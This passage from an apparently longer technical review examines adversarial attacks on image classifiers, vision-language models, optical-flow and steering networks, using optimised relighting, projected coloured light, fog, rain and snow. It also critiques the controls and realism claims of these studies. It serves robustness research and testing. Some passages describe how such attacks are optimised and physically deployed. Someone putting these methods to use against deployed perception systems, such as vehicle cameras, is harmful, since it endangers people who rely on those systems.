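An older attack that paints shadows onto the image lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy only to 84%, with the same naturalness score of 2.11. Later attacks, including one that adds rain, use ITA as their baseline.

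Liu and colleagues suggest that larger models resist the attack somewhat better, and the smallest version did lose the most accuracy and the largest the least. Size cannot fully explain the losses, because Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 and OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which share a design but were trained on different collections of images, lost 34 and 42 points respectively.

### Half the damage comes before the search

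OpenCLIP's accuracy fell by 51 points under optimised light and by 26 under random light alone. Random light also accounted for half of the loss for Meta-CLIP, about a third for EVA-CLIP and three fifths for OpenAI's CLIP. Most of the loss in naturalness also came from random light. Meta-CLIP's rating fell from 3.65 to 2.24 under random light, and optimising the light lowered it by only another 0.09.

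As with the faces that ARNet redrew, the 26 points may come from the new light or from other changes IC-Light may have made, such as blurring a texture, altering a colour or redrawing a small object. Having IC-Light redraw each photograph under plain, even light close to the original would separate the two, but Liu and colleagues do not report this control.

ITA's random light is also very different from ordinary light. Each light has a radius of at most 50 pixels, while many COCO photographs measure 640 by 480. Even three widely spaced lights of the maximum size leave about two thirds of a light map that size almost black. The random condition therefore covers dim scenes with a few bright spots, but not an overcast noon or an evenly lit office. A 26-point loss under these lights is weak evidence of how large the loss would be under everyday changes of light.

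EVA-CLIP correctly named the objects in 93% of the randomly relit pictures, so the objects must still be recognisable in most of them. OpenCLIP's errors on these pictures are therefore real errors, whether light or artefacts caused them. This argument does not extend to the optimised pictures, because ITA made a separate set against each version of CLIP, and Liu and colleagues do not report whether EVA-CLIP or a person could still name the objects in the set made against OpenCLIP.

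The search finds lighting that lowers accuracy more than random light does. Meta-CLIP's accuracy was 81% under random light and 64% under the searched light, while GPT-4o's naturalness rating differed by only 0.09. That difference is too small to interpret, because the ratings for random light range from 2.24 to 2.56 across the four models, even though random light does not depend on the model. At least by GPT-4o's rating, then, a general loss of quality does not explain the extra 17-point drop.

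Some of the search's advantage may come from the number of attempts, since each photograph gets one draw of lights in the random condition and up to 4,000 in the optimised condition. A random search with the same number of attempts would show how much CMA-ES contributes. The number of lights seems to matter less, as Liu and colleagues used three in the main experiments but found the highest success rate with two.

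### Captions and answers

Liu and colleagues then gave the relit pictures to models that write captions and answer questions. GPT-4 judged how consistent each caption was with the reference and whether each answer was correct. The scores are percentages.

| Model | Captions, clean | Captions, random | Captions, optimised | Answers, clean | Answers, random | Answers, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
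| LLaVA-1.5 | 78.6 | 69.0 | 63.7 | 68 | 59 | 48 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 72.1 | 69.2 | 61.6 | 64 | 50 | 43 |
| OpenFlamingo | 70.2 | 66.4 | 53.9 | 45 | 40 | 19 |
| BLIP-2 (ViT-L) | 75.1 | 67.4 | 60.9 | 63 | 48 | 38 |
| BLIP-2 (EVA-CLIP) | 75.0 | 69.5 | 62.0 | 54 | 51 | 33 |
| InstructBLIP | 76.5 | 69.0 | 63.2 | 68 | 57 | 44 |

The optimised pictures lowered caption scores by 10 to 16 points and answer scores by 20 to 26. Liu and colleagues call this a transfer attack because they optimised the pictures only to spoil classification. But they tested each model on pictures made against the image encoder listed for it, which was OpenAI's CLIP for the first four rows and EVA-CLIP for the last two. The result shows that pictures that mislead an encoder also worsen performance on the tasks built on it, but it is weaker evidence about a model whose encoder the attacker has never used.

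The share of the damage caused by random light varies widely across tasks. Random light accounts for 14 of the 21 points that LLaVA-1.6 lost in question answering, but only 3 of the 21 that BLIP-2 lost with EVA-CLIP.

EVA-CLIP lost 14 points in classification, while the two models built on it lost 21 and 24 in question answering. One reason may be that relighting can obscure details without hiding an object's category. Sheep in a dim photograph, for example, are still recognisable but harder to count. Another reason may be that relighting changes the correct answer. If it turns a white vase orange, "orange" is a reasonable answer to a question about the vase's colour, but a judge using the original answer will mark it wrong. The same applies to a caption that mentions night. A separate score for questions that don't involve colour or time of day, only objects, would be easier to interpret.

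### LightD: from two colours to thousands of pixels

IC-Light normally takes a text prompt or a background picture, and both can change the scene behind the subject. *Light as Deception* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by giving IC-Light a picture of light alone, a smooth gradient from one colour to another. The paper's attack, LightD, has three stages.

First, GPT-4o proposes a start colour, an end colour and a direction for a colour gradient based on the photograph. Second, the attack adjusts the two colours and the weight of the first one. Unlike ITA, it computes gradients through IC-Light and the model under attack, then moves each parameter a small step in the harmful direction. Third, it adjusts the pixels of the picture of the light individually, no longer restricting the picture to a colour gradient. At every step it resizes this picture to five resolutions, relights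 the photograph with each and sums the resulting gradients, so that the change does not depend on a single resolution.

The loss in both optimisation stages combines the error of the captioning or answering model with the similarity between the relit and original photographs, measured by another version of CLIP. The similarity term should keep the content recognisable, but it does not require the reference picture to still represent possible lighting. The published update rule also does not limit how much a pixel in that picture can change.

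Yang and colleagues tested each stage on 1,000 COCO photographs with BLIP-2 as the captioner. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which compares each caption with several written by people and gives more weight to informative words than to common ones. A higher score means a closer match.

| What the attack optimises | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| Nothing (clean photographs) | 1.330 |
| Colours and weight only | 1.136 |
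| Pixels of the lighting picture only | 0.868 |
| Both | 0.811 |

The full attack lowered CIDEr by 0.519. Optimising the pixels alone lowered it by 0.462, or 89% as much, and optimising the parameters alone lowered it by 0.194. Most of the damage therefore comes from the pixel stage, which is the least closely tied to describable lighting. A photographer could try to reproduce "blue from the left, fading to black", but a picture with thousands of separately adjusted pixels may not correspond to any lamp or window. IC-Light's response to such a picture may owe more to quirks of the network than to light.

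Even the drop of 0.194 may not be due to the search, because the experiments do not include relighting without optimisation. The comparison labelled "random" randomises only the starting colours, which the attack then optimises as usual. Random starting colours led to a CIDEr of 0.829, against 0.811 with GPT-4o's proposals, so GPT-4o made little difference to the attack's effect.

GPT-4o's role in keeping the light natural is also doubtful. Yang and colleagues present it as a way to find colours that suit the scene, and its colours scored slightly better than random ones on the NIQE image-quality measure (8.352 against 8.475). But in the prompt in their appendix, they ask for a combination that will "effectively obscure the details in the image", and suggest dark colours such as black. A caption that omits a detail hidden by the dark is less complete than the original, but it is hardly a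 mistake.

Across models, the full attack did the following on COCO:

| Model and task | Clean | LightD | NIQE, clean | NIQE, LightD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPCap, captions (CIDEr) | 1.094 | 0.211 | 9.530 | 8.650 |
| BLIP, captions (CIDEr) | 1.355 | 0.502 | 5.788 | 9.783 |
| BLIP-2, captions (CIDEr) | 1.330 | 0.811 | 9.516 | 8.352 |
| BLIP, answers (% correct) | 86.5 | 58.3 | 5.788 | 5.720 |
| BLIP-2, answers (% correct) | 56.8 | 40.3 | 9.516 | 8.240 |

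Lower NIQE scores are better, and Yang and colleagues cite the low scores on most models as evidence that the images look natural. The exception on COCO is BLIP captioning, where the score worsened from 5.788 to 9.783, while three attacks that only shift colours stayed between 5.67 and 5.83 and did less damage. BLIP's score also worsened on the Flickr30K dataset, from 5.621 to 9.823.

The scores for the untouched photographs are also odd. They are about 9.5 in the CLIPCap and BLIP-2 tests but 5.8 in the BLIP tests, although a photograph's quality does not depend on which model captions it. The experimenters may have resized the pictures differently for each model or drawn different samples, and in either case scores from different models' tests are not comparable. Where LightD's pictures score better than real photographs, the better NIQE score probably reflects a cleaner or smoother image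 rather than more believable light.

### Does staying inside a relighting model preserve the physics?

Liu and colleagues argue that ITA's lighting is largely physically plausible. ITA's three blobs add together, as light from separate sources does. The search changes only the input to IC-Light, which learned from a vast number of pictures how light falls on things, so its outputs should respect what they call physical lighting priors. Earlier attacks brightened or darkened a patch with a hard edge, whereas IC-Light redraws the whole scene and so removes the visible seam. The perceptual penalty guards against extreme exposure. GPT-4o's ratings, which cover physical consistency as well as appearance, are at least as high for ITA as for the shadow attack on every version of CLIP, although ITA does far more damage.

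This is a good argument for preferring ITA to painted patches. Searching over twelve numbers also leaves much less room for noise than LightD's last stage. But the argument holds only if IC-Light can turn any map of light into a picture that real lamps could produce, and there are reasons to doubt that it can.

The blobs in ITA's map have no depth. If a lamp is one metre from a cup and four metres from the wall behind it, and both face the lamp, the wall receives a sixteenth as much light as the cup by the inverse-square law. But the rim of the cup and the wall beside it may be neighbouring pixels in the photograph, so the map gives them almost the same brightness. The map also doesn't record which way a surface faces or whether something blocks the light. IC-Light has to infer depth, orientation and shadows from its training, and it may do so well for a cup on a table but badly for a bicycle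 wheel.

Its developers, Zhang and colleagues, warn that training without suitable constraints is likely to produce a "structure-guided random image generator" instead of a tool for editing light. The additivity penalty they use to prevent this does not guarantee correct light in any given picture, and ITA may select for pictures where the penalty fails.

A comparison with real light suggests that the gap can be large. In *Physically-Based Lighting Generation for Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) filmed a robot arm under white light, then filmed the same movements under a blue lamp at its side. They relit the white-light film with IC-Light and measured an LPIPS distance of 0.53 from the real blue-light film. The distance was 0.33 for a method that first estimates the shapes and materials in the scene and then calculates the new light. The comparison favours that method,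 because it received a map of the light estimated from the real film, while IC-Light received only the words "blue LED light". The test covers ten short sequences from one laboratory, but it compares generated light directly with a real lamp, which neither ITA nor LightD does.

Jin and colleagues also used the relit films to train robots for unfamiliar lighting. Compared with training on the original films alone, adding IC-Light's versions lowered average success by about three percentage points, while adding the physically based versions raised it by almost 39. This suggests that IC-Light's pictures did not closely match the six real lighting conditions in the test.

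An experimenter could partly check ITA's outputs without a lamp by relighting the photograph with each of the three lights alone, converting the pixel values to amounts of light and adding the three results. If the sum differs clearly from the picture with all three lights on, that picture breaks the rule that light from separate sources adds. Reporting the failure rate separately for pictures that pass this check would show how far the attack depends on pictures that break the rule.

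### A simulator with one dial

A 3D simulator stores the position of every wall and chair, so it can relight them without guessing. *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulator to attack navigation agents, which follow written instructions such as finding a certain object in a house. The attack changes only one number, the brightness of the indoor lighting. At each step, it tries a slightly brighter and a slightly darker setting and keeps the one that leaves the agent farther from its goal.

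When the agent SPOC had to find an object, random brightness made it fail in 23% of the episodes it had completed under normal light, and optimised brightness made it fail in 60%. For a second agent, FLaRe, the figures were 12% and 47%. A generator's artefacts cannot explain the gap between random and optimised brightness, because both sets of scenes pass through the same renderer and differ only in brightness.

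The search's advantage over random brightness could still come partly from repeated attempts. The search stops as soon as any setting makes the agent fail, while the random test tries only one brightness per episode. In a preliminary test, Li and colleagues set the same brightness for 200 episodes at once and varied it in small steps. The success rate rose and fell irregularly, and the best and worst settings differed by just under ten percentage points. The settings that caused failure varied by episode, and no brightness was especially bad for SPOC overall. A small change in the agent's view may be enough to send it down another corridor. Running each episode many times under unchanged light would show how often SPOC fails by chance.

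A second version of the attack also switches the lights on and off when this turns the agent away from its target. One switch per episode raised the failure rate from 60% to 63%, and three raised it to 65%. The rate reached 96% only when the number of switches was unlimited. Every frame in such an episode is physically possible, but the flickering sequence does not resemble the household use of lamps that motivated the study.

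### Coloured light on real objects

Neither ITA nor LightD includes a test under a real lamp. *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, April 2026) presents an attack designed with such a test in mind. The attack adds one triangular patch of coloured light, described by nine numbers for its position, size, shape and colour. A genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates the best candidates from each round, searches for a patch that lowers CLIP's confidence in the correct label and shifts that confidence across the wrong ones.

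On the same 300 COCO photographs, the digital version did much more damage than ITA.

| CLIP version | Clean | ITA | Triangular patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 46% | 29% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 64% | 23% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 84% | 36% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 51% | 11% |

The share of questions answered correctly fell from 68% to 24% for LLaVA-1.5 and from 63% to 6% for BLIP-2 with the ViT-L encoder. The size limit restricts the triangle to about 5% of a square picture, so it rarely hides the whole object. But it can cover the part that identifies the object or add a bright shape that CLIP misclassifies as something else. In one example, CLIP labelled a bed as a kite.

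These results are only loosely comparable with ITA's. Zhao and colleagues allowed up to 10,000 candidates per photograph, against ITA's 4,000, and reported neither a random triangle for comparison nor a naturalness rating. Without the random triangle, readers cannot tell how much of the damage any bright shape would have done.

The digital patch also differs from a projected light, which can only add light to a surface. The patch lays a colour over the photograph at half transparency, so a colour with a value of 0 darkens a wall from a brightness of 200 to 100. In the physical tests, the experimenters restricted the search to colours they had measured through the camera, which removes part of the problem.

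For those tests, they projected optimised patches onto everyday objects and filmed them for five to seven seconds with a phone on a tripod. Several models failed on the resulting frames. One described a bowl on a shelf as a coffee table with a built-in sink, and others mistook a backpack for a vase or a computer mouse for a remote control.

Unlike relit photographs, these films are guaranteed to be physically possible, because real light, surfaces and a camera produced them. No generator has altered the objects, and anyone in the room can confirm that the object being filmed is a backpack.

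Zhao and colleagues give the share of misclassified frames for individual films that they selected as successful, but no overall failure rate across a fixed set of objects. Frames from a few seconds of film with a still camera are nearly identical, so a high share shows that the effect is stable in that one set-up, but not that it would persist if the camera moved slightly or the daylight changed.

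The models also ranked differently in the digital and physical tests. In the digital tests, OpenAI's CLIP was the most vulnerable of the four and EVA-CLIP the least. In the physical examples, EVA-CLIP and OpenCLIP had the higher failure rates, and the attention of OpenAI's CLIP often stayed on the object. With so few examples, this may be chance, but it is a reason not to rank models for real-world use by their digital scores. Like the patterns projected onto faces, a sharp-edged triangle of coloured light tests robustness to deliberate interference more than to ordinary lighting.

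### Tests on newer models

The models targeted in these attacks on captioning, question answering and classification date from 2021 to early 2024, with LLaVA-1.6 among the newest. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues chose the same models as ITA to match its experiments. The results therefore do not show how the leading models of 2026 respond to optimised relighting.

Some models from 2025 have been tested under controlled changes in light, without an adversarial search. In *SynDORBench*, Yee, Wang and colleagues (2026) rendered a single person in a desert, in a field or on a wharf, in the morning, at noon, in the evening and at midnight. They placed the camera 5.4, 10.8 or 23 metres away and asked 16 open models and GPT-4o-mini whether a person was visible. All the models are small, with at most about eight billion parameters.

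Averaged over lighting and viewpoint, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right in 86% of cases at 5.4 metres and 80% at 23 metres. InternVL3-8B fell from 85% to 72%, and GPT-4o-mini from 83% to 70%. Gemma 3 4B had the highest accuracy at close range, 95%, but that figure is misleading because its macro-F1, which gives equal weight to pictures with and without a visible person, was only 50%. If 95% of the pictures show a visible person, a model that always answers yes will have 95% accuracy and a macro-F1 of about 49%.

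These averages do not isolate the effect of light, and the scenes are rendered. But the benchmark also checks whether labels still hold in the dark, which ITA and LightD leave open. Yee and colleagues had people judge whether the person in each of 2,000 dark pictures was visible, then trained a classifier on those judgements to label the rest. An attack that applied the same rule would count a model's error only when a human viewer could still see the answer, so it could not succeed just by making the scene too dark.

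## Optimised rain, fog and snow from explicit weather models

An explicit weather model is a formula that adds fog, rain or snow to a photograph, and an attack searches over the formula's parameters. Anyone who has the parameters can work out how each pixel changed, whereas a network such as IC-Light leaves doubt about what else it has altered. Whether the result still counts as weather depends on which parameters the search may change, and the studies differ greatly on this.

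### The fog equation

Fog removes some of the light travelling from an object to the camera, and it scatters daylight into the same line of sight. The standard equation, which Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, used to add fog to street photographs, has one term for each effect:

I = J × t + A × (1 − t), with t = exp(−β × d)

Here J is the pixel's brightness in clear air and I is its brightness in fog. The airlight A is the brightness of the fog itself, and the transmission t is the fraction of the object's light that reaches the camera. The transmission decreases as the distance d or the fog density β increases.

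Suppose β is 0.03 per metre, the airlight is 0.8, and a dark car with a brightness of 0.2 stands 50 metres away. Then t = exp(−1.5), or about 0.22, and the car's brightness becomes 0.2 × 0.22 + 0.8 × 0.78, or about 0.67. A white van of brightness 0.9 at the same distance becomes 0.82, so their difference in brightness shrinks from 0.7 to about 0.16. At 10 metres, t is still 0.74, and the dark car's brightness rises only to 0.36.

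The density β also determines visibility, the distance at which t falls to 5%. Visibility is about 3/β, or 100 metres in this example. Meteorologists count conditions as fog only when visibility is below one kilometre, so β must be at least 0.003.

### One density for the scene, or one for every pixel

With a single β and a single A, the equation describes uniform fog, and a search has only two parameters to adjust. Two pixels at the same distance have the same transmission, and nearer objects are always clearer than farther ones.

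If every pixel has its own β, these constraints disappear. Take two neighbouring pixels on a dark wall 50 metres away, again with a brightness of 0.2. A β of 0.01 raises one to 0.44, and a β of 0.05 raises the other to 0.75. By choosing β, the search can give each pixel any value between its clear brightness and the airlight, or beyond that range if A is also free. The equation is then just another way to write pixel noise. Real fog does drift in banks, but the lines of sight of two neighbouring pixels pass through almost the same air. In a camera with 1,000 pixels across a 60-degree view, they are only about 5 centimetres apart at that wall.

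*AdvHaze* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2021) tested adversarial haze on image classifiers, using distances estimated by a neural network. The attack started with haze brightness A = 0.9 and density β = 0.1 and took ten steps of 0.01, so neither value could change by more than 0.1. It fooled four classifiers on only 3% to 9% of ImageNet photographs when each picture had a single A and β, but on 96% to nearly 100% when both could vary across the picture.

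Both versions used the same equation and step limits, so almost all of the damage comes from the pattern of the haze, not its thickness. Gao and colleagues consider the uniform version too restricted to make a good attack, but its result is more useful to a tester because it suggests that these classifiers cope well with uniform haze, at least within that narrow range.

They argue for the varying version because sunlight is uneven and real air is not uniform. They acknowledge that tuning every pixel freely gives noisy pictures, so they blur A and β, but they do not give the blur's width. The width matters a great deal, because a blur across a tenth of the picture would leave something like fog banks, while one across three pixels would leave noise. The NIQE image-quality score differs little between the versions (about 5.0 for uniform haze and 5.7 for varying haze).

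A more recent attack on aerial photographs comes even closer to plain noise. In *Physically-Induced Atmospheric Adversarial Perturbations*, Zhuang, Xie and colleagues (2026) blend a cloudy random texture with the photograph, at 60% fog to 40% scene. They use no distances, which is reasonable because all of the ground is about equally far from a camera looking straight down. The search then adjusts every pixel of the fog in 20 steps of one brightness level each (on a scale of 0 to 255), with a slight blur after every step.

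Gao and colleagues' published settings limit how far the search can alter the picture. It can change the fog texture by up to twenty levels, which the two blending steps reduce to fewer than ten in the final image. They allowed ten levels for the ordinary noise attacks used for comparison. Fog of the same density left most classifiers with more than 90% of their clean accuracy before the search, but after it the attack succeeded on 97% of the pictures in one collection and almost all in the other. The fog lowers the scene's contrast, but most of the errors come from a faint pattern about as strong as ordinary adversarial noise.

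Foggy pictures optimised against three networks also fooled five others, in 84% of cases on the larger collection, and did so more often than any of the noise attacks tested. Zhuang and colleagues attribute this to the smoother structure of fog. The networks may share a weakness to smooth, low-contrast patterns, but that would not show how they perform in real fog.

### Rain as streaks

A falling drop moves while the camera's shutter is open, so it leaves a streak. To imitate this, the attack in *Adversarial Rain Attack and Defensive Deraining for DNN Perception* (Zhai, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2020) scatters bright dots over 0.5% of the pixels, shifts them step by step in one direction and adds up the shifted copies. The attack searches over the strength of the dots, the direction and length of the streaks, and the brightness along each streak. Because a picture holds hundreds of streaks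 with separate brightness settings, the search has far more freedom than a description such as "heavy rain from the left" suggests. The method ignores distances and the light in the scene. It works on single pictures, so it doesn't have to keep motion consistent between frames.

Zhai and colleagues compared this rain with ordinary rendered rain that covered the same area. On Inception v3, the classifier used in the search, the success rate was 45.5% for ordinary rain and 98.6% for optimised rain. On three other classifiers, it was 42% to 44% for ordinary rain and 50% to 62.5% for optimised rain. The search added 53 points on Inception v3 but only about 9 to 19 on the others, so most of the gain was specific to Inception v3. The smaller gains are hard to interpret because the two kinds of rain came from different renderers and were matched only in area.

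The experimenters then tried to reproduce the harmful rain outdoors, using a watering can to control the amount of water and an electric fan to control its direction. An object detector failed on the resulting photographs too. But they could not reproduce the brightness of the streaks, and they acknowledge that the real and digital pictures do not look very similar. They report no failure rate and no trial with the can and fan set differently, so any water in front of the object might have had the same effect.

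Drops on the lens are easier to produce physically. *AdvRain* (2023) searches for the positions of 20 simulated drops on a lens, and lowers the average accuracy of one ImageNet classifier by more than 45%. In *Adversarial Attack with Raindrops* (2023), the experimenters sprayed real water on a sheet of glass and moved it in front of the camera for five seconds per image. They counted a success if at least one frame fooled the classifier. Because the drops were real, every frame is physically possible. This success rate measures how often at least one arrangement of drops causes an error, so it is much higher than the error rate of a typical frame.

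### The 2026 rainy-day attack

Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic Decoupling–Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies*, brought optimised rain to vision-language models. Six numbers describe their rain:

- the brightness of the drops
- their density, or number per unit of area
- their length
- their width
- their direction
- the amount of blur

The attack draws the rain at several sizes and adds the layers together, so that a picture contains both fine drizzle and broad streaks.

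It also changes the light with a map of blobs like ITA's, but it multiplies each pixel by a gain instead of using a network to redraw the scene. The gain is half the map's value plus one half. Where no blob reaches, the gain is 0.5, so the picture is half as bright there.

The search has two stages. In stage one, the pattern of rain stays fixed and only its mixing weight w changes:

new image = (1 − w) × photograph + w × rain layer

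The attack chooses w to minimise the difference between CLIP's similarity to the correct label and its similarity to the highest-scoring wrong label, with penalties for large changes to the picture. Stage two keeps w fixed and uses CMA-ES to search over the drops and lights until a wrong label scores higher than the correct one by a set margin. Further penalties discourage changes in structure, shifts in average brightness and very bright spots.

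The tests used the same 300 COCO photographs and models as ITA. The last two columns give the accuracy lost when the experimenters removed one component of the attack.

| CLIP version | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, attacked | Points lost, full attack | Points lost, no lighting changes | Points lost, no multi-scale drops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 35% | 62 | 36 | 12 |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 42% | 56 | 45 | 17 |
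| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 58% | 40 | 31 | 13 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 54% | 39 | 27 | 20 |

ITA left OpenCLIP at 46%, so the rain did more damage to that model, as it did to two of the other versions. ITA was slightly stronger on OpenAI's CLIP, leaving it at 51%, against 54% for the rain. The search had targeted only classification, but the rainy pictures also lowered the scores of six captioning and question-answering models, by 22 to 34 points for captions and 27 to 33 for answers.

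The drops matter more than the lighting on all four versions. Hu and colleagues describe the two as complementary, but only the OpenCLIP results clearly support this. OpenCLIP lost 62 points under the full attack, more than the sum of the 36 and 12 points it lost when one part was missing. On the other three versions, the full attack caused a smaller loss than the sum, so the drops and the lighting partly caused the same errors.

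The experiments have no random condition. The nearest substitute is stage one alone, where only w varies. On Meta-CLIP, stage one succeeded in at most 12.7% of cases, compared with 56% for the full attack, which suggests that the search over drops and lights matters. But stage one also lacks the optimised lighting, and its penalties may have kept the rain weak.

### How much of it is rain?

The mixing weight can be as high as 0.7, which leaves the photograph with 30% of its contrast. At that weight, the formula has the same form as the fog equation with t = 0.3, except that t does not depend on distance. In the worked example, where visibility is 100 metres, t falls to 0.3 at about 40 metres, so a cup on a table fades as much at the highest weight as a car 40 metres away in that fog. Hu and colleagues do not report which weights the search chose, so it is unclear how many pictures came near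 the maximum.

The rain also appears in indoor scenes. The 30 categories include beds, toilets and cakes, and few photographs of those show a place where it could rain. The lighting is questionable outdoors as well, since rain clouds usually make daylight more even instead of concentrating it in bright patches. Street lamps on a wet night could create such patches, but most of these photographs don't show that kind of scene.

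Hu and colleagues call the pictures physically plausible but report no realism rating from people or a model. GPT-4o judged the captions and answers, not the look of the images. Two of their penalties limit changes to the picture by comparing its structure and its neural network features with those of the clear original. These penalties keep the rain moderate but don't make it realistic, because a photograph of a real downpour would also score badly on them. ITA did report naturalness ratings, though they were low. No one checked whether people could still name the objects, which is the obvious test at a weight of 0.7.

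### Snow with depth and motion

The most physically detailed of these attacks has a different target: optical flow networks, which estimate how far each pixel moves between two video frames. *Distracting Downpour* (Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn, 2023), which extends a 2022 workshop paper on adversarial snow, places 3,000 particles in the three-dimensional scene. Each falls a set distance between the frames. The renderer draws near flakes larger than far ones, hides those behind objects, and shifts them all correctly when the camera moves. Adding motion blur turns the particles into rain, and using 60 large, faint particles instead produces fog.

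The search can change each particle's colour and transparency and nudge its position before and after the fall. A penalty discourages large nudges, especially for particles near the camera. The basic motion and the shape of the flakes stay fixed. Schmalfuss and colleagues list eight earlier weather attacks. Only *AdvHaze* accounts for distance, and none of the eight keeps the weather consistent over time.

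The table shows how far the estimated flow moved, in pixels, when snow was added to scenes from Sintel, an animated film with known distances and camera positions. The last column gives the effect of a strong attack that uses faint pixel noise.

| Flow network | Random snow | Optimised snow | Pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 11.95 | 16.83 | 11.77 |
| FlowNetCRobust | 10.29 | 16.28 | 13.82 |
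| SpyNet | 6.75 | 9.94 | 7.83 |
| RAFT | 5.03 | 10.32 | 12.96 |
| GMA | 4.14 | 9.85 | 12.83 |
| FlowFormer | 3.27 | 7.10 | 14.68 |

Random and optimised snow come from the same renderer with the same number of flakes, so random snow is a better control than the one used for streaked rain. Random snow alone causes 71% of the change for FlowNet2 but 42% for GMA. FlowFormer resists snow best and pixel noise worst, so a network's score under noise attacks is a poor guide to how it handles bad weather. Schmalfuss and colleagues explain that the accurate networks pick out individual flakes, while the others spread the flakes' motion over the surrounding area.

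This explanation points to a problem with the measure. Snowflakes move, so a network that correctly tracks one reports a different flow at those pixels than it did in clear air, and the measure counts the difference as damage. Some of the change under both kinds of snow is therefore correct. But the optimised snow pushes the networks towards reporting no motion at all, which is clearly wrong when both the flakes and the camera are moving.

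Each optimised flake could exist, and the example pictures look much like random snow, but the joint arrangement of 3,000 flakes is improbable. Schmalfuss and colleagues accept that nobody can arrange snow this way and present the attack as a worst case for testing. The random column is therefore the better estimate of the effect of real snowfall.

### What named parameters buy, and what they leave out

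When a weather model has only a few parameters, engineers can describe a failure as a specific weather condition and act on it. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) show this without an adversarial attack in *Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather*. They edit road photographs with five controls, for fog, low light, rain, falling snow and snow on the ground, and look for the settings at which a vehicle detector's F1 score (which combines missed vehicles and false alarms) falls below 0.65. With the fog control at half (β = 0.03) and low light at its maximum, YOLO11s fails with a score of 0.643, while two other detectors pass with 0.663 and 0.667, even though YOLO11s is the best of the three in clear weather. Hu and colleagues could have reported their results in the same way, but they analyse which objects the models mistake, not which rain the search favours.

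Named parameters also let testers set physically meaningful limits. A tester who wants no fog thicker than 100-metre visibility can cap β at 0.03, whereas a MUNIT style vector has no entry for visibility. Separate caps can still allow impossible combinations, so Li and colleagues also forbid rain and falling snow in the same picture. Nor does a physical limit guarantee that a labelled object stays visible. In their thickest fog, with a β of 0.06, a car 60 metres away keeps less than 3% of its contrast. The test still counts a failure to detect that car as a miss, which is sensible for deciding when a camera can be trusted but does not show that the detector performs worse than a person.

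The larger weakness is that the formula omits the side effects of the weather. Sakaridis and colleagues found that fog added to sunny streets does not look much like real fog, because the sharp shadows and high contrast remain. They kept only overcast scenes in which their software had taken the airlight from the sky, which left 550 of 3,475 finely labelled photographs. Rain has more side effects, since it darkens the asphalt, makes headlights and traffic lights reflect in the road, and hangs behind lorries as spray, while the sky turns grey. The rain attacks by Zhai and colleagues and by Hu and colleagues add none of these effects, apart from a change in brightness. Li and colleagues do edit the wetness of the ground, but someone has to think of each further effect and write a formula for it. A translation network trained on rainy photographs can learn to add a wet road and a grey sky together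 without anyone describing either.

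## Translated weather as a test of steering networks, one frame at a time

A translation network changes the weather in a picture but doesn't supply the correct output for the new picture. A classifier can usually be tested against the original label, because a van is still a van in the rain. A steering network outputs an angle, and no human driver's angle was recorded for the generated rain. Software testers call a source of correct outputs an oracle, and the lack of one the oracle problem. Tian, Jana and colleagues (2017) point out in *DeepTest* that specifying the correct behaviour in detail would amount to recreating a human driver's logic.

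Testers therefore rely on a metamorphic relation. Let θo be the network's angle for the original frame and θt its angle for the translated one. The simplest relation requires

|θo − θt| < ε

where ε is a bound that the tester chooses. If the network steers 3 degrees to the left in sunshine and 5 degrees to the left in generated rain, the difference is 2 degrees and the frame passes. If it steers 9 degrees to the right in the rain, the difference is 12 degrees, which counts as an error at a bound of 10 but not at a bound of 20.

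### What the rule assumes

The relation assumes that weather does not change the correct steering angle. That is reasonable for light rain on a well-marked road. But heavy snow can hide the lane markings, and a careful driver will then follow the tracks of the car ahead, which may run half a metre to one side. A driver may also steer around standing water, or give a cyclist more room on a wet road. A good network would change its angle in these cases too, and a tight bound on the change would count it as an error. A loose bound avoids this but misses real errors.

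Later papers have tried to improve on *DeepTest*'s rules. *AutoMT* (2025) stores relations that each list a type of road, an edit and the behaviour expected of the car. A vision-language model describes the test frame so that the system can pick a relation that fits. A relation for heavy rain could require the car to slow down, which a bound on the change in steering cannot express.

The simple relation also doesn't test whether θo was right. A network that steers straight ahead whatever the camera shows satisfies it on every frame. And if a network wrongly steers 12 degrees to the left on a straight road in sunshine but correctly goes straight in the rain, the test records the correct steering as an error.

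Tian and colleagues avoid this by comparing the new angle with θh, the angle that a human driver chose in the original frame:

(θh − θt)² ≤ λ × MSE

Here MSE is the network's mean squared error on the original frames, and λ sets the tolerance. A network that always goes straight now fails on bends. But the bound depends on the network, so one with larger errors on the original frames is allowed larger errors in the rain. Of the three networks in the study, Rambo had an MSE of 0.05 and Epoch 0.10, apparently on a scale where 1 means 25 degrees. With λ at 5, Rambo could be wrong by up to 12.5 degrees and still pass, and Epoch by almost 18.

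Some edits clearly change the correct steering angle. If a test rotates the whole picture by 30 degrees, nobody can say what the steering angle should be without looking at the picture. Tian and colleagues therefore left out any simple edit that raised the network's average error by more than a set amount. This filter removes edits that change the correct angle, but it also removes edits that the network handles badly, which are the ones a tester wants. The researchers did not apply the filter to rain and fog because they assumed the angle should stay the same.

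### From filters to a translation network

DeepTest made its fog and rain with Photoshop filters. The three networks came from a 2016 competition run by Udacity, an online school, in which entrants predicted a driver's steering angle from camera images. The number of errors across all three depended heavily on the tolerance:

| Tolerance λ | Errors in fog | Errors in rain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9,018 | 6,133 |
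| 5 | 4,448 | 741 |
| 10 | 2,801 | 63 |

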